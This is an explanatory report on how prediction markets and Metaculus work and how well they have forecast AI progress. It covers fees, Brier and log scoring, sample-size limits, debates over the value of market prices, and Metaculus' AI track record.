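# Are prediction markets on AI progress well calibrated, and what biases do they show?

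## How prediction markets work and how their accuracy is scored

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. A contract pays a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so people can read a price of 70 cents as a 70% probability. Researchers at the University of Iowa ran an early market on the 1988 US presidential election. Today two large exchanges, Polymarket and Kalshi, list contracts on sport, elections, cryptocurrency prices, the weather and artificial intelligence. The AI contracts cover, for example, which company's model will lead a public ranking at the end of the month, or whether a laboratory will release a new system before a given date.

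AI makes up a small part of prediction-market trading. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, counted about $23.7 billion of purchases on Polymarket between November 2022 and March 2026. Sport, politics and crypto accounted for 90% of that money. The Tech category, which would include most AI contracts along with all other technology, accounted for 1.1%, or $260 million. There is therefore little data for judging whether a price on an AI question can be trusted, and anyone trying to do so needs to know what can push a price away from the true probability and how many resolved questions it takes to detect the difference.

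### From purchase to payout

*How event contracts work*, from the brokerage Robinhood, gives the example of a yes contract trading at 47 cents. The exchange and Robinhood each charge one cent, so the buyer pays 49 cents. If the event happens, the contract pays $1 and the buyer gains 51 cents; if not, the buyer loses the 49 cents. The buyer can also sell at the market price before the outcome is known. Someone who expects the event not to happen can buy a no contract, which pays $1 if it doesn't. One yes and one no contract together always pay exactly $1, so their prices should add up to about $1. If yes trades at 47 cents, no should trade at about 53.

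On both exchanges, traders deal mainly with one another. A maker posts an order, and a taker accepts it. Ignoring fees, a trader who puts the chance of the event at 60% expects a yes contract to pay 60 cents on average, so she buys at 47 cents, which pushes the price up. A trader who puts the chance at 30% buys no, which pushes it down. The price settles where buying on the two sides balances. The argument for reading that price as a probability is that anyone with better information has a financial incentive to trade and move it again.

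Fees weaken the reading a little. In a 2022 filing with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures markets, Kalshi gave its general trading fee in dollars as

fee = 0.07 × C × P × (1 − P), rounded up to the next cent,

where C is the number of contracts and P the price in dollars. Allium's *Kalshi Fees*, a data company's guide, has the same formula. On 100 contracts at 50 cents the fee comes to $1.75. A buyer of yes at 50 cents therefore profits on average only if the true probability exceeds 51.75%, and a buyer of no only if it lies below 48.25%. A trader whose estimate falls between those figures has no reason to act. Polymarket used the same curve at a lower rate for technology, 0.04, in the schedule that applied until 20 November 2026, and charged only the taker; there the fee on 100 contracts at 50 cents was $1. Costs like these blur a mid-range price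 by a point or two. They weigh more on cheap contracts: 100 Kalshi contracts at 10 cents cost $10 and carry a fee of 63 cents, more than 6% of the stake. Kalshi's prices also stop at 1 cent and 99 cents, so no price there can express a chance of one in a thousand.

Traders' attitudes to risk also affect what they will pay for a contract. An illustrator who expects to lose work when a better image model comes out might pay 40 cents for a contract on its release while thinking the chance is 30%, because the payout would arrive when she needs it. Another trader may enjoy betting on long shots. A dollar locked up until 2030 is also worth less than a dollar today, which affects many markets on AI but hardly any on football matches.

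Even when traders pay no fees and are indifferent to risk, a market's price can differ from their average belief. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) credits this point to a 2006 paper by the economist Charles Manski. Suppose 100 traders stake $1 each on whether some release will happen. Sixty of them put the chance at 65%, and forty put it at 10%. At a price of 60 cents, the sixty optimists can buy 100 yes contracts with their $60, and the forty pessimists can buy 100 no contracts at 40 cents each with their $40, so supply meets demand. That price corresponds to a 60% chance, but the traders' average belief is 43%. When people disagree sharply, as they do about AI, the price depends on how much money is bet on each side as well as on how likely traders think the event is. A price of 60 cents may still be a good forecast, but theory does not guarantee it, so one has to check past prices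 against outcomes.

### The four sites

Kalshi is a US exchange, supervised by the CFTC, where customers bet dollars. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, traders must be at least 18, and the company verifies their identity and forbids people with inside information about an event from trading on it. Kalshi's *Market Outcomes* explains that each contract's terms name the source that decides the outcome. Kalshi's own markets team then finalises the result, often within about three hours, according to its *Market FAQs*. The winning side receives $1 per contract, and Kalshi's *Market Settlement* lists no settlement fee when the outcome is a plain yes or no.

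Where a customer lives can also matter, because several US states regard some of Kalshi's contracts as unlicensed gambling. Levy (2026), in *Federal appeals court panel gives Nevada a win*, reported in August that roughly 20 states were in litigation over prediction markets and that Nevadans could not trade Kalshi's sports, entertainment and election contracts. In November, another appeals court ruled against Kalshi in a dispute with Maryland over sports betting (The Defiant, *Kalshi Loses Maryland Sports-Betting Appeal in Split Ruling*, 2026). These cases are not about AI contracts.

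Polymarket runs two exchanges. The older and larger one, Polymarket International, uses a blockchain and takes cryptocurrency. US law has barred Americans from it since 2022, though many have found ways to use it, according to the Associated Press article *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (2026). Polymarket US opened at the end of 2025 under CFTC regulation, takes dollars and offers far fewer contracts.

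The two also settle questions differently. According to Polymarket Guide, a markets team on the US exchange checks the resolution criteria, the written rules for what counts as yes. On the international exchange, anybody may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the proposal stands. A first objection starts a new round, and a second objection sends the question to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Polymarket says the whole disputed process takes four to six days. Voters on the losing side forfeit part of their holdings to the winners, so each has a reason to guess how the others will vote. The true outcome is usually the obvious guess, but it may not be in some disputes over wording.

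Manifold is a play-money exchange. Anyone can open an account and trade with points called mana, which have had no cash value for most of the site's history. Anyone can also write a question, and the person who wrote it normally decides how it resolves. Manifold can therefore quickly cover odd or distant AI questions that no regulated exchange would list, but its rules are uneven and its traders have weaker incentives to be accurate.

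Metaculus users enter probabilities instead of trading, so the site is not a market. It combines their entries into a "community prediction", which Metaculus describes as a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Anyone can take part, and users compete for leaderboard places, medals and some tournament prizes rather than profit. Only the site's administrators can resolve a question. They can also declare it ambiguous, or annul it if events have overturned one of its assumptions, and in either case nobody receives a score.

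Metaculus' record is still relevant to AI markets. AI is one of the site's main subjects, and Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists its question on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) among its most cited. Commentators quote its percentages next to market prices as if the two were the same kind of number. More importantly, comparing Metaculus with the exchanges can help explain errors in market prices, because a Metaculus forecast carries no fee, ties up no money and needs no trading partner. If both err in the same direction on AI, the likely cause is what people believe about AI, but if only the exchanges err, the cause may be how trading works.

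### Calibration and the scores

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this means grouping forecasts with similar probabilities, such as all those near 70%, and calculating what share of the events in each group happened.

Good calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher et al., 2026) reports that about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve yes. Someone who answered "30%" to every one of them would be almost perfectly calibrated, but the answers would not separate likely events from unlikely ones. A useful forecaster also has to give high probabilities to events that will happen and low probabilities to those that will not. Statisticians call this resolution or refinement, but this report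 calls it discrimination to avoid confusion with the resolving of questions.

The Brier score rewards both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. This report also uses the log score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

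| Forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | happened | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 70% | happened | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 60% | did not happen | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 10% | did not happen | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Average | | 0.12 | 0.37 |

Someone who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.69. The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A forecast of 99% for an event that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.98, where the worst possible is 1, and a log score of 4.6, where there is no upper limit.

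Under both scores, forecasters get the best expected result by stating the probability they believe. If the true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q.

A Brier score alone doesn't show whether a market is calibrated. The score equals miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus a term that depends only on how often the events happen. For the person who always says 30% on Metaculus, the first two parts are zero and the last is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A score of 0.20 on such questions is therefore only slightly better than what someone could get by knowing the base rate, though it is clearly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Le computed the split for six subjects on Kalshi, none of them technology. Politics had the worst calibration of the six but the best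 Brier score, 0.119 against 0.185 for sport, because political prices were much better at separating events that happened from those that didn't.

To describe the shape of a market's errors, researchers fit a curve to past prices and outcomes. Le uses the standard one,

logit(P) = a + b · logit(p),

where p is the price, P is the probability that past outcomes imply for contracts at that price, and logit(x) means the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x). The logit turns a probability into log odds: 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.85 and 10% becomes −2.2. The fitting procedure chooses the a and b under which the observed outcomes were most probable, which amounts to finding the correction that gives the prices their best log score.

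If a is 0 and b is 1, prices need no correction. The calibration slope b measures whether prices are too close to 50% or too far from it. With a at 0 and b at 1.5, a 70-cent contract has a 78% chance and a 10-cent contract a 4% chance, so prices are too close to 50%. With b at 0.7, the same contracts have chances of 64% and 18%, so prices are too far from 50%. The intercept a shifts all the chances in one direction. With a at −0.5 and b at 1, contracts at 70, 50 and 10 cents have chances of 59%, 38% and 6%, so yes contracts are overpriced throughout. The intercept is of particular interest for AI. Where yes means that some advance arrives by a deadline, a negative intercept means that traders expected AI to move faster than it did.

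The two numbers have to be interpreted together, because b has its plain meaning only when a is near zero. Le also found that b varies with the subject and with the horizon, the time left before a question resolves, so a correction fitted to election prices can't be assumed to work for AI markets. Horizon also affects the plain scores, since almost any market will score well an hour before a company's scheduled launch. Two sites' scores are comparable only if they cover the same questions at the same horizon.

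### Why AI questions are hard to score

Bosse and colleagues point out that it takes many questions to tell a good 70% forecast from a bad 60% one, because each question resolves only as yes or no. Suppose a market prices a set of events at 70% and their true probability is 60%. By the formula above, the error adds (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01 to the expected Brier score of each question. Chance affects the score of a single question far more, since a 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

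The usual standard in statistics allows a 5% risk of a false alarm and asks for an 80% chance of catching a real error. By that standard the number of independent questions needed is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1]² ≈ 170.

Detecting an error of ten points takes 170 contracts, all priced at about 70 cents, because contracts at other prices test other parts of the scale. Detecting an error of five points takes about 680.

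Samples that large are hard to get for AI questions. Early in 2026, Polymarket was resolving about a thousand questions a month and Kalshi close to five thousand, according to *Mantic Monday*, a column in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, but most were not about AI. In more than three years of Polymarket data, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found 4,308 traded Tech contracts, which the exchange had grouped into 1,016 events. An event is a question with one or more possible answers, each of which trades as its own contract. If each event contributed one price and the events were spread evenly over ten price bands, each band would hold about a hundred. That is too few even for the ten-point error, and only some Tech events are about AI.

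The questions are also not independent. Suppose ten AI contracts all trade at 30 cents in the same month. One pays out if a certain laboratory releases its next model by the 30th. Others depend on whether that laboratory tops a public ranking, whether any model reaches a given score on a mathematics test, or whether a rival loses its lead. The laboratory then releases a strong model earlier than expected, and all ten contracts resolve yes. An analyst who treats them as independent would put the chance of this at 0.3 to the tenth power, about one in 170,000, and conclude that the market is badly calibrated. But if all ten outcomes depended on that release, the market effectively made a single forecast of 30%, and events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten. The market's average Brier score for the month is 0.49, but it would have been 0.09 if the laboratory had kept to its schedule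 and all ten contracts had resolved no, even though the traders' skill is the same in both cases.

As a rule of thumb, if questions come in clusters of m, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a cluster, then n questions carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Polymarket's Tech events hold a little over four contracts each on average, though at least half hold only one and the largest holds 47. With clusters of four and a correlation of 0.5, which is a guess for illustration, it would take 425 questions to match the information in 170 independent ones. Grouping questions by event misses some of the correlation, because a surprise release can affect outcomes in events that the exchange lists separately.

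A large number of trades does not solve this problem. Le analyzed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, accounting for the links among trades in the same event made the margins of error around 50 times larger than they would be if every trade were independent. Because a margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the Kalshi trades held roughly 1/2,500 of the information that their raw count suggests. Likewise, the strength of the evidence from millions of AI trades depends on the number of separate surprises behind them, which may be a few dozen a year.

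The questions that have resolved are also a skewed sample. A contract on whether something will happen before 2030 can resolve yes on any day before then, but it normally resolves no only when 2030 arrives. A tally made in 2026 therefore includes the early yeses but omits the questions that will later resolve no, which makes forecasters look too cautious about AI. According to Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's figures, by March 2026, 9.5% of the money spent on Polymarket's Tech contracts was in questions without a known payoff, compared with 3% in sport. An analyst can avoid the distortion by counting only questions whose deadline has passed, whichever way they resolved, but that leaves even fewer questions, mostly short-term ones.

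## Three views of what market prices on AI are worth

Because so few AI questions have resolved, people who use these prices rely on general arguments about markets and on the record in other subjects, especially elections. Some take a price of 70 cents to mean a 70% chance. Others think the price is informative but biased in ways that researchers have measured, so they adjust it before using it. A third group thinks accuracy matters little, because the questions that attract traders are seldom the ones anybody needs answered. Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, has argued for parts of all three views.

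### Taking the price as a probability

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed betting markets as a source of public information before the World Wide Web existed. In the Cato Institute's 2026 podcast *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, he called knowing which way a price will move a "money pump". That profit is the incentive to correct wrong prices described in the previous section.

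Hanson also argues that uninformed traders make prices more accurate in the end, because the money they lose pays for research. He divides traders into "wolves", who know something, and "sheep", who trade for fun, for insurance or for some other reason unrelated to information. Wolves can't make money from each other on average, so they look for sheep. Suppose fans of one AI laboratory buy its contracts in a "best model" market out of loyalty, and push the price to 60 cents when the true chance is 45%. A "no" contract then costs 40 cents and pays 55 cents on average. The more loyal fans there are, the more a careful trader can earn, and the more hours she can justify spending on studying release schedules. Hanson says manipulators improve prices in the same way, because they also trade without information.

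A study of 1.7 million trading accounts fits this view. *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, an article the researchers wrote for City AM, attributes the accuracy of prices to about 3% of accounts, which consistently profit at the expense of the rest. The researchers did not single out AI contracts.

Hanson puts more weight on the track record than on theory. He says that decades of comparisons on the same questions at the same time have found markets about as accurate as polls and committees, or substantially better. Twenty-two economists, including Kenneth Arrow, made a similar case in *Science* in 2008. Their examples were elections, printer sales and the weather (Bloomberg Government, *Prediction Markets Get a Lot Wrong, and One Thing Right*, 2026).

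The exchanges' chief executives go further. *Kalshi points to a Trump win* (Schwartz, 2024) reported that Tarek Mansour of Kalshi considered his market more reliable than polling. Mansour also calls Kalshi a "truth machine", and Shayne Coplan of Polymarket uses nearly the same phrase, according to Free Systems' *Building the truth machine*. Both men are selling a product, but Alexander, who is not, wrote in *Mantic Monday* in January 2026 that traders in a contract on the fall of Iran's leader had probably found the best probability existing knowledge allowed. That market had several thousand traders and $6 million in it, far more than a typical AI contract attracts.

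### A 95% favourite loses

Critics' best example of a miss is the Wisconsin primary of 11 August 2026. Schumacher (2026) reported in *Latest Betting Odds Give Francesca Hong A 70% Chance* that Kalshi's price on 20 July implied a 70% chance of Hong winning the Democratic nomination for governor, and that customers had bet more than $1.7 million on the race. By election day, her price was about 95% on Kalshi and 96% on Polymarket. David Crowley then beat her by 39.81% to 39.34%, according to Evans (2026) in *Prediction Markets Miss Again as Crowley Upsets Hong*.

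Polymarket deleted a post advertising Hong's 96% chance, while Kalshi's founders defended the forecast. Mansour pointed out that a 95% price leaves the underdog about one chance in twenty, and Luana Lopes Lara wrote that "5% is not 0%" (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*).

They interpret the price correctly. If 95% favourites never lost, 95 cents would be too low a price for them. A reader also cannot infer from the price of a bet on who will win how close the result will be.

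Still, the loss is some evidence against the market. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that Kalshi's 95% favourites win 95% of the time, and gives a 10% chance that they win only 85% of the time. A loss is three times as likely in the second case, so after Wisconsin her 10% should rise to 25%. If Hong had won, it should have fallen only to 9%. Telling the two possibilities apart reliably would take roughly 50 independent contracts at 95 cents, by the formula in the previous section.

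Correct predictions deserve the same caution. Just before the 2024 presidential election, Polymarket's price gave Donald Trump about a 60% chance, while Metaculus' forecast gave him 50%. In Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced*, Alexander calculated that Trump's victory should lower his confidence that Metaculus' number was better only from 90% to 88%. Yet the exchanges owe much of their reputation to that election. Their markets picked the winner in every state, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the same national swing moved many of the states together.

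Critics, by contrast, list misses. In May 2026 Thomas Massie lost a Kentucky primary after being priced at about 75% to win, and in June Spencer Pratt, at a similar price, failed to reach the run-off for mayor of Los Angeles. If the prices were right and the races independent, the chance of Massie, Pratt and Hong all failing was about 0.3%. But that calculation leaves out every favourite who won, and nobody can judge calibration without them.

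Josh Marshall made a better criticism the morning after the vote, in Talking Points Memo's *‘Prediction’ Markets Get Trounced in Hong’s Defeat* (2026). Recent polls had put Hong ahead by about 20 points or more, and Marshall thinks traders had copied them. Once the first results contradicted the polls, the two candidates' prices swung back and forth all evening, which suggested to him that traders had no other information. Yglesias (2026), in *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?*, likewise finds markets useful for checking the conventional wisdom but thinks they add little to polling. A price of 95% may have been the best forecast those polls allowed. If so, the price was reasonable, but the informed traders in Hanson's argument had added no new information to it.

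Some of the best-informed people also had a reason not to bet. Wisconsin law forbids people from betting on an election in which they vote, and in July the state's elections commission warned that a wager could disqualify a ballot, according to NPR's *Kalshi attacks Wisconsin law banning election bets as 'voter suppression'* (2026). AI markets may share both weaknesses. Traders can copy a public ranking of models much as they copied polls, and staff at AI laboratories, who know the most about upcoming releases, may lose their jobs if they trade.

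### Correcting the price first

Academic researchers who study Kalshi and Polymarket mostly take a middle position, though none of the work described here is mainly about AI. Investment Officer reports that Felix Reichenbach and Martin Walther, who examined more than 124 million Polymarket trades, think the prices have practical value for investors even though traders buy "Yes" and default options too often. SportsGameOdds, a data vendor, reports in *Prediction Markets Beat Professional Forecasters* that Karl Whelan and colleagues at University College Dublin found Kalshi's prices to be informative and increasingly accurate towards the close. The studies by Le and by Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, introduced in the previous section, also treat prices as useful but systematically flawed.

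The reasoning is that traders' errors can cancel if some overestimate a chance and others underestimate it, but they add up if most traders are drawn to the yes side or to cheap contracts with large payouts. Informed traders then correct the price only as far as is profitable. Alexander lists the obstacles they face: taxes, transaction costs, the risk that the exchange settles the question wrongly, and better uses for the money. The remaining error should be similar across contracts, so a researcher can measure it on past contracts and reverse it, for example with the logit formula in the previous section.

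Alexander's account of the 2024 election shows how traders can fail to correct a price even in a huge market. A French trader known as Theo bet an estimated $30 million to $75 million on Trump at Polymarket. Alexander thought the price would have been about 54% without Theo's bets, instead of 60%. Matching his money would have taken 15,000 to 35,000 people betting $2,000 each against him. Few people had heard of Polymarket, understood the election, could use cryptocurrency and were willing to risk that much. Theo won and may have been right, but Alexander objects that the probability of an election result can't depend on how rich one bettor is. He expects such episodes to become rarer as more people trade.

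Some errors in market prices are noise, which a formula can't remove. Joshua Clinton, who co-wrote a study of political contracts from 2024, told DL News that similar markets had different prices and that their daily changes were largely unrelated. He concluded that traders were often reacting to each other and not to political news. A correction curve can shift all 70-cent contracts to 65%, but it can't identify which ones happen to be too high today.

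Anyone correcting an AI price also has to know which way to correct it. The classic finding in betting research is that bettors overrate long shots, but the election forecaster Nate Silver holds that on prediction markets they overrate favourites, according to Blockworks' *Thursday Links* from August 2026. For an AI contract at 90 cents, assuming an intercept of zero, the corrected chance is 93% with a calibration slope of 1.2 (favourites are underpriced) and 85% with a slope of 0.8 (favourites are overpriced).

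### Accurate prices on the wrong questions

Dan Schwarz makes the fullest case that the markets cover the wrong questions in "Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?", a spring 2026 essay in the magazine Asterisk. Schwarz set up Google's current internal prediction market in 2020, later served as chief technology officer of Metaculus, and now runs FutureSearch, a company that supplies AI forecasters. He calls himself a long-time optimist about prediction markets, which makes his disappointment more persuasive. But his company offers an alternative to the markets, so he has an interest in one of his conclusions, that chatbots will replace them.

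Schwarz began with about 194,000 markets that Kalshi and Polymarket ran between January 2024 and 8 March 2026. He removed sport, crypto prices, weather, entertainment and other categories that he judged never useful, which left 13,500. He then used FutureSearch's software to sort these by the kind of benefit they might bring to people who don't bet. After this step, 6,797 remained, or 3.5% of the original number.

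| Possible benefit | Example of a question | Markets | Money traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring risks | Will Pakistan strike India by Friday? | 2,821 | $3.8 billion |
| Planning around policy | Will the US ban TikTok? | 1,710 | $1.42 billion |
| Interpreting news | Will the US have a recession in 2026? | 1,647 | $1.25 billion |
| Checking leaders' claims | Will Trump carry out a threatened strike on Iran? | 184 | $173 million |
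| New information | Which laboratory will have the top AI model on a given date? | some dozens on AI | $25 million on AI |

The AI markets hold less than 0.4% of the money in the other four categories combined. Even by the lowest estimate, Theo's bet on one election was larger than all the money in the AI markets.

The amount of money in a market shows only that bettors like the question. Schwarz judges a market's usefulness by whether individuals, firms, the media or policymakers want its forecast for their own purposes. Markets that track risks meet this test. Energy traders and shipping companies can use the contracts on the 2026 Iran war, and newspapers quote them. But a story must already be big before enough people trade on it, so Schwarz thinks these markets help people follow known dangers rather than discover new ones. Kalshi's weekly COVID-19 contracts, launched in 2021, drew about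 $8,000 each. One on whether German cases would pass 35,000 stood at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and resolved yes. No hospital system or health agency seems to have adopted the forecasts.

Schwarz finds that prices in three of the categories are accurate but that hardly anybody needs them. Contracts on US interest rates hold 85% of the money in the news category, and futures markets and professional economists already forecast those rates. Two-thirds of the money on leaders' claims is speculation about the Epstein files. Most of the policy money is in a few famous questions, such as $288 million on a government shutdown. He makes an exception for 196 markets on tariffs, which he thinks gave businesses information they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

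Schwarz sees the opposite problem with AI. Many people want better forecasts, but the contracts are poor. Kalshi's "Best AIs this week?" markets cover too short a time to guide a decision, and they resolve by Arena, a vote-based ranking that, he says, AI experts don't consider credible. He can't imagine these markets being much use to a firm choosing a supplier or a policymaker choosing a regulation. Longer contracts that resolved by the same ranking would fix only the short time span.

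Schwarz also tested the exchanges' claim that more money makes prices more accurate. He compared prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement with the outcomes. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the total, those with more trading were more accurate. Among shorter ones, he found no statistically significant link. The accuracy of the potentially useful markets improved until early 2025 and then stopped improving. These results are weaker evidence than the counts. The mix of questions changes from year to year, so a fall in accuracy may only mean that the questions got harder. Traders can also change the prices they offer when news breaks, even if nobody buys, so a market with little trading can still have up-to-date prices.

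In Collier's *Behind the scenes*, an interview about the essay, Schwarz said that the best accuracy people achieve on questions about the future of AI is "not that much better than random chance". He gave no figures. If he's right, AI prices could be calibrated and still be of little use to a planner. He nevertheless said the exchanges were close to providing "great information" on AI, and thought the easiest improvement was to write better questions. He considers a question good if a skilled forecaster keeps changing her mind about it as she learns more.

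Others have reached similar conclusions. Alexander listed the questions behind important disagreements, including whether the AI bubble will pop, whether scaling will lead to artificial general intelligence, whether AI will be misaligned, and whether selling American chips to China will help it win the AI race. He noted that such questions often take years to resolve, depend on a condition or are hard to judge. Andrew Hall of Stanford, who writes Free Systems, found that most political contracts have almost no traders. He would like to see markets on AI legislation and on whether AI will displace more than 10% of jobs in a given sector by 2030.

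Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish offered an explanation in the magazine Works in Progress in May 2024. Shares and bonds grow over time, but a prediction market only moves money between traders, minus fees, so savers have no reason to put money there. Gamblers want quick results. Whitaker and Mazlish expected prediction markets to stay unpopular, but they were wrong because the exchanges found many questions that resolve quickly. The commentator Richard Hanania credits their essay with changing his mind. In the summer of 2026, he still thought prices were pretty well calibrated, but he no longer expected the markets to settle deep disagreements.

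### Replies to the demand test

Hanson, who was not answering Schwarz directly, agrees with part of the criticism. He says the exchanges earn their money from traders, so they list what traders enjoy. He doesn't mind the sports betting, because it helps pay for technology that serious markets can use later. He proposes that people who want a question answered subsidise a market on it. For example, a company that needed to know when AI could do a certain job could pay market makers to keep a contract on that question active. Hall would have the exchanges spend some of their sports revenue on such subsidies.

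Schwarz's forecast that people will simply ask a chatbot has also drawn an objection from Hall, who argues that AI systems work from information they can read, while a market rewards people for acting on information they have not published. One of his examples is an expert who notices a remarkable new ability in the model she is using. He adds that mispriced contracts show AI forecasters where effort is worthwhile.

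Schwarz's test may undercount users, because a shipping firm or an investment fund that acts on a market price has no reason to announce it. Political campaigns are also potential customers, and Kennard (2026), in *Political Operatives Warn Campaigns*, reported that operatives were advising them not to take the markets seriously. Steve Schale, a Democratic strategist, objected that bettors are not representative of voters. That is a poor argument about accuracy, since traders needn't resemble voters to predict what they will do, but it is evidence of weak demand, which supports Schwarz.

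### Questions that evidence could answer

The disagreement comes down to several factual questions:

- Among AI contracts at about 70 cents, do about 70% resolve yes? Anyone who takes prices at face value needs this to be true of AI questions, and not only of elections and sport.
- When forecasts about AI miss, do they tend to expect progress too soon or too late? A consistent direction would give people who correct prices something to correct.
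- Are unlikely AI outcomes overpriced, as the classic bias would suggest, or do traders overrate favourites, as Silver believes?
- Do AI prices become more accurate as more money enters and the deadline approaches? Hanson's argument about wolves and sheep predicts that more uninformed money will help.
- How often does an AI question turn on its wording, or on the ranking chosen to settle it, when the underlying progress is not in dispute?
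- Do insiders at AI companies make prices more accurate? Hanson expects so, but Computational Complexity's *Prediction Markets Redux* (2026) warns that, in the long run, fear of insiders could drive away other traders and the knowledge they bring.
- Has anyone made a better decision because of a market price on AI? Schwarz's case would weaken considerably if firms or governments could point to examples.

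## How the Metaculus crowd did on AI questions

The longest scored record of forecasts about AI comes from Metaculus. Its results can show whether a large group of interested people could forecast AI at all, but not how well markets work, because Metaculus is not a market. The main analyses appeared in 2021 and 2023 and cover questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release or within a few months after it.

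### The first resolved questions

In July 2021 an analyst scored the crowd's forecasts on 64 resolved AI questions. The answer was a yes or no for 41 of them, a number for 16 and a date for 7. The analyst used the forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, because people often know the answer shortly before a question resolves, which makes late forecasts look more skilful than they are. The yes-or-no questions had short horizons, with a median of 77 days.

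Most of the questions were about whether some development would occur by a given date. The crowd's Brier score was 0.203, the same as would be expected if its probabilities were perfectly calibrated. But its forecasts were too high overall, implying that 17 or 18 of the 41 developments would happen when 11 did. This kind of error may not show up in the Brier score, which improves when unlikely developments happen less often than forecast and worsens when likely ones do, so the two effects can cancel. In hindsight, answering 27% to every question would have scored 0.196, slightly better than the crowd.

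If the forecasts had been right and the questions independent, there would have been about a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer developments happening. But the questions were not independent, since a slow year in AI research affects many of them at once. The evidence was also weaker when the analyst used the probabilities of more sceptical users, those at the 25th percentile, which gave a 25% chance of so few developments.

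On the numeric questions, eight results showed faster progress than the crowd expected and eight showed slower progress. But the crowd was overconfident. Only two of the 16 results fell inside the ranges it had given a 50% chance of containing them, when about eight should have. If the ranges had been right and the questions independent, the chance of two or fewer results falling inside would have been about 0.2%.

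Seven date questions had resolved, six of them earlier than the crowd expected. This is little evidence of bias, because 34 other date questions were still open, and any events running later than expected would be among them. The analyst therefore looked at all 41. The crowd had given five of them at least a 75% chance of resolving by the time of the analysis, but only two of those five had. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that later published its own analysis, summarised the 2021 result as weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did.

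### Was the crowd close to chance?

In March 2023 another analyst pointed out that, according to Metaculus' own track-record page, the crowd's Brier score was 0.237 on questions in the category "artificial intelligence" and 0.126 across all categories. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the analyst described the AI forecasts as close to random.

Metaculus (2023) replied that May with *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, objecting that the category held only some of the site's AI questions. Metaculus instead counted four AI-related categories, which held 64 yes-or-no questions (a different set from the 64 of 2021) with 10,497 forecasts by 2,052 users. The crowd scored 0.207 on these questions. Metaculus averaged each question's score over the whole time it was open, so a forecast that stood for two months counted twice as much as one that stood for a month.

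A calibrated forecaster who always said either 29% or 71% would also score about 0.207. To see how much luck could matter, suppose all 64 forecasts were of this kind. Each question scores 0.08 if the likelier outcome occurs and 0.50 if it doesn't. If the questions are independent, the average has a standard error of about 0.024, so the 95% range around 0.207 runs from 0.16 to just over 0.25. The crowd probably did better than someone who always says 50%, which would score 0.25, but 64 questions are barely enough to show it. If the questions were related in ways that halved their effective number, the range would extend to about 0.27.

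Metaculus ran a simulation that assumed every forecast gave the true probability. It drew random outcomes many times and found that the score was worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the runs. Metaculus concluded that the data could not rule out perfect calibration, and that critics therefore could not call the crowd "near chance". The first conclusion is sound, but the second doesn't follow, because forecasts can be calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

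A better test is whether the crowd beat the base rate. In the narrow "artificial intelligence" category, 36.5% of the yes-or-no questions resolved yes, so answering 36.5% every time would have scored 0.232, about the same as the crowd's 0.237. Always answering the base rate in the 2021 set would have scored 0.196. The crowd's 0.207 on the wider set lies between these two base-rate scores, so it may or may not have beaten the base rate there. Forecasters could not have known the exact base rate in advance, so this is a demanding standard.

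### Why AI scored worse than other subjects

The March 2023 analyst also compared scores at fixed times before resolution. Metaculus publishes two combined forecasts. The community prediction is the recency-weighted median described earlier, and the Metaculus Prediction comes from an algorithm that gives more weight to users with good track records and moves the result away from 50%.

| Time before resolution | Community, all subjects | Community, AI | Metaculus Prediction, AI | AI questions |
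|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 0.092 | 0.198 | 0.128 | 46 |
| 1 month | 0.112 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 40 |
| 6 months | 0.127 | 0.240 | 0.119 | 21 |
| 1 year | 0.145 | 0.254 | 0.107 | 13 |

The community's scores on AI questions were much worse at every horizon, and a year ahead they were no better than always predicting 50%. The lower rows include only questions that stayed open long enough, so the columns don't track how one set of forecasts improved over time. That is presumably why the algorithm seems to have done better a year ahead than at the end.

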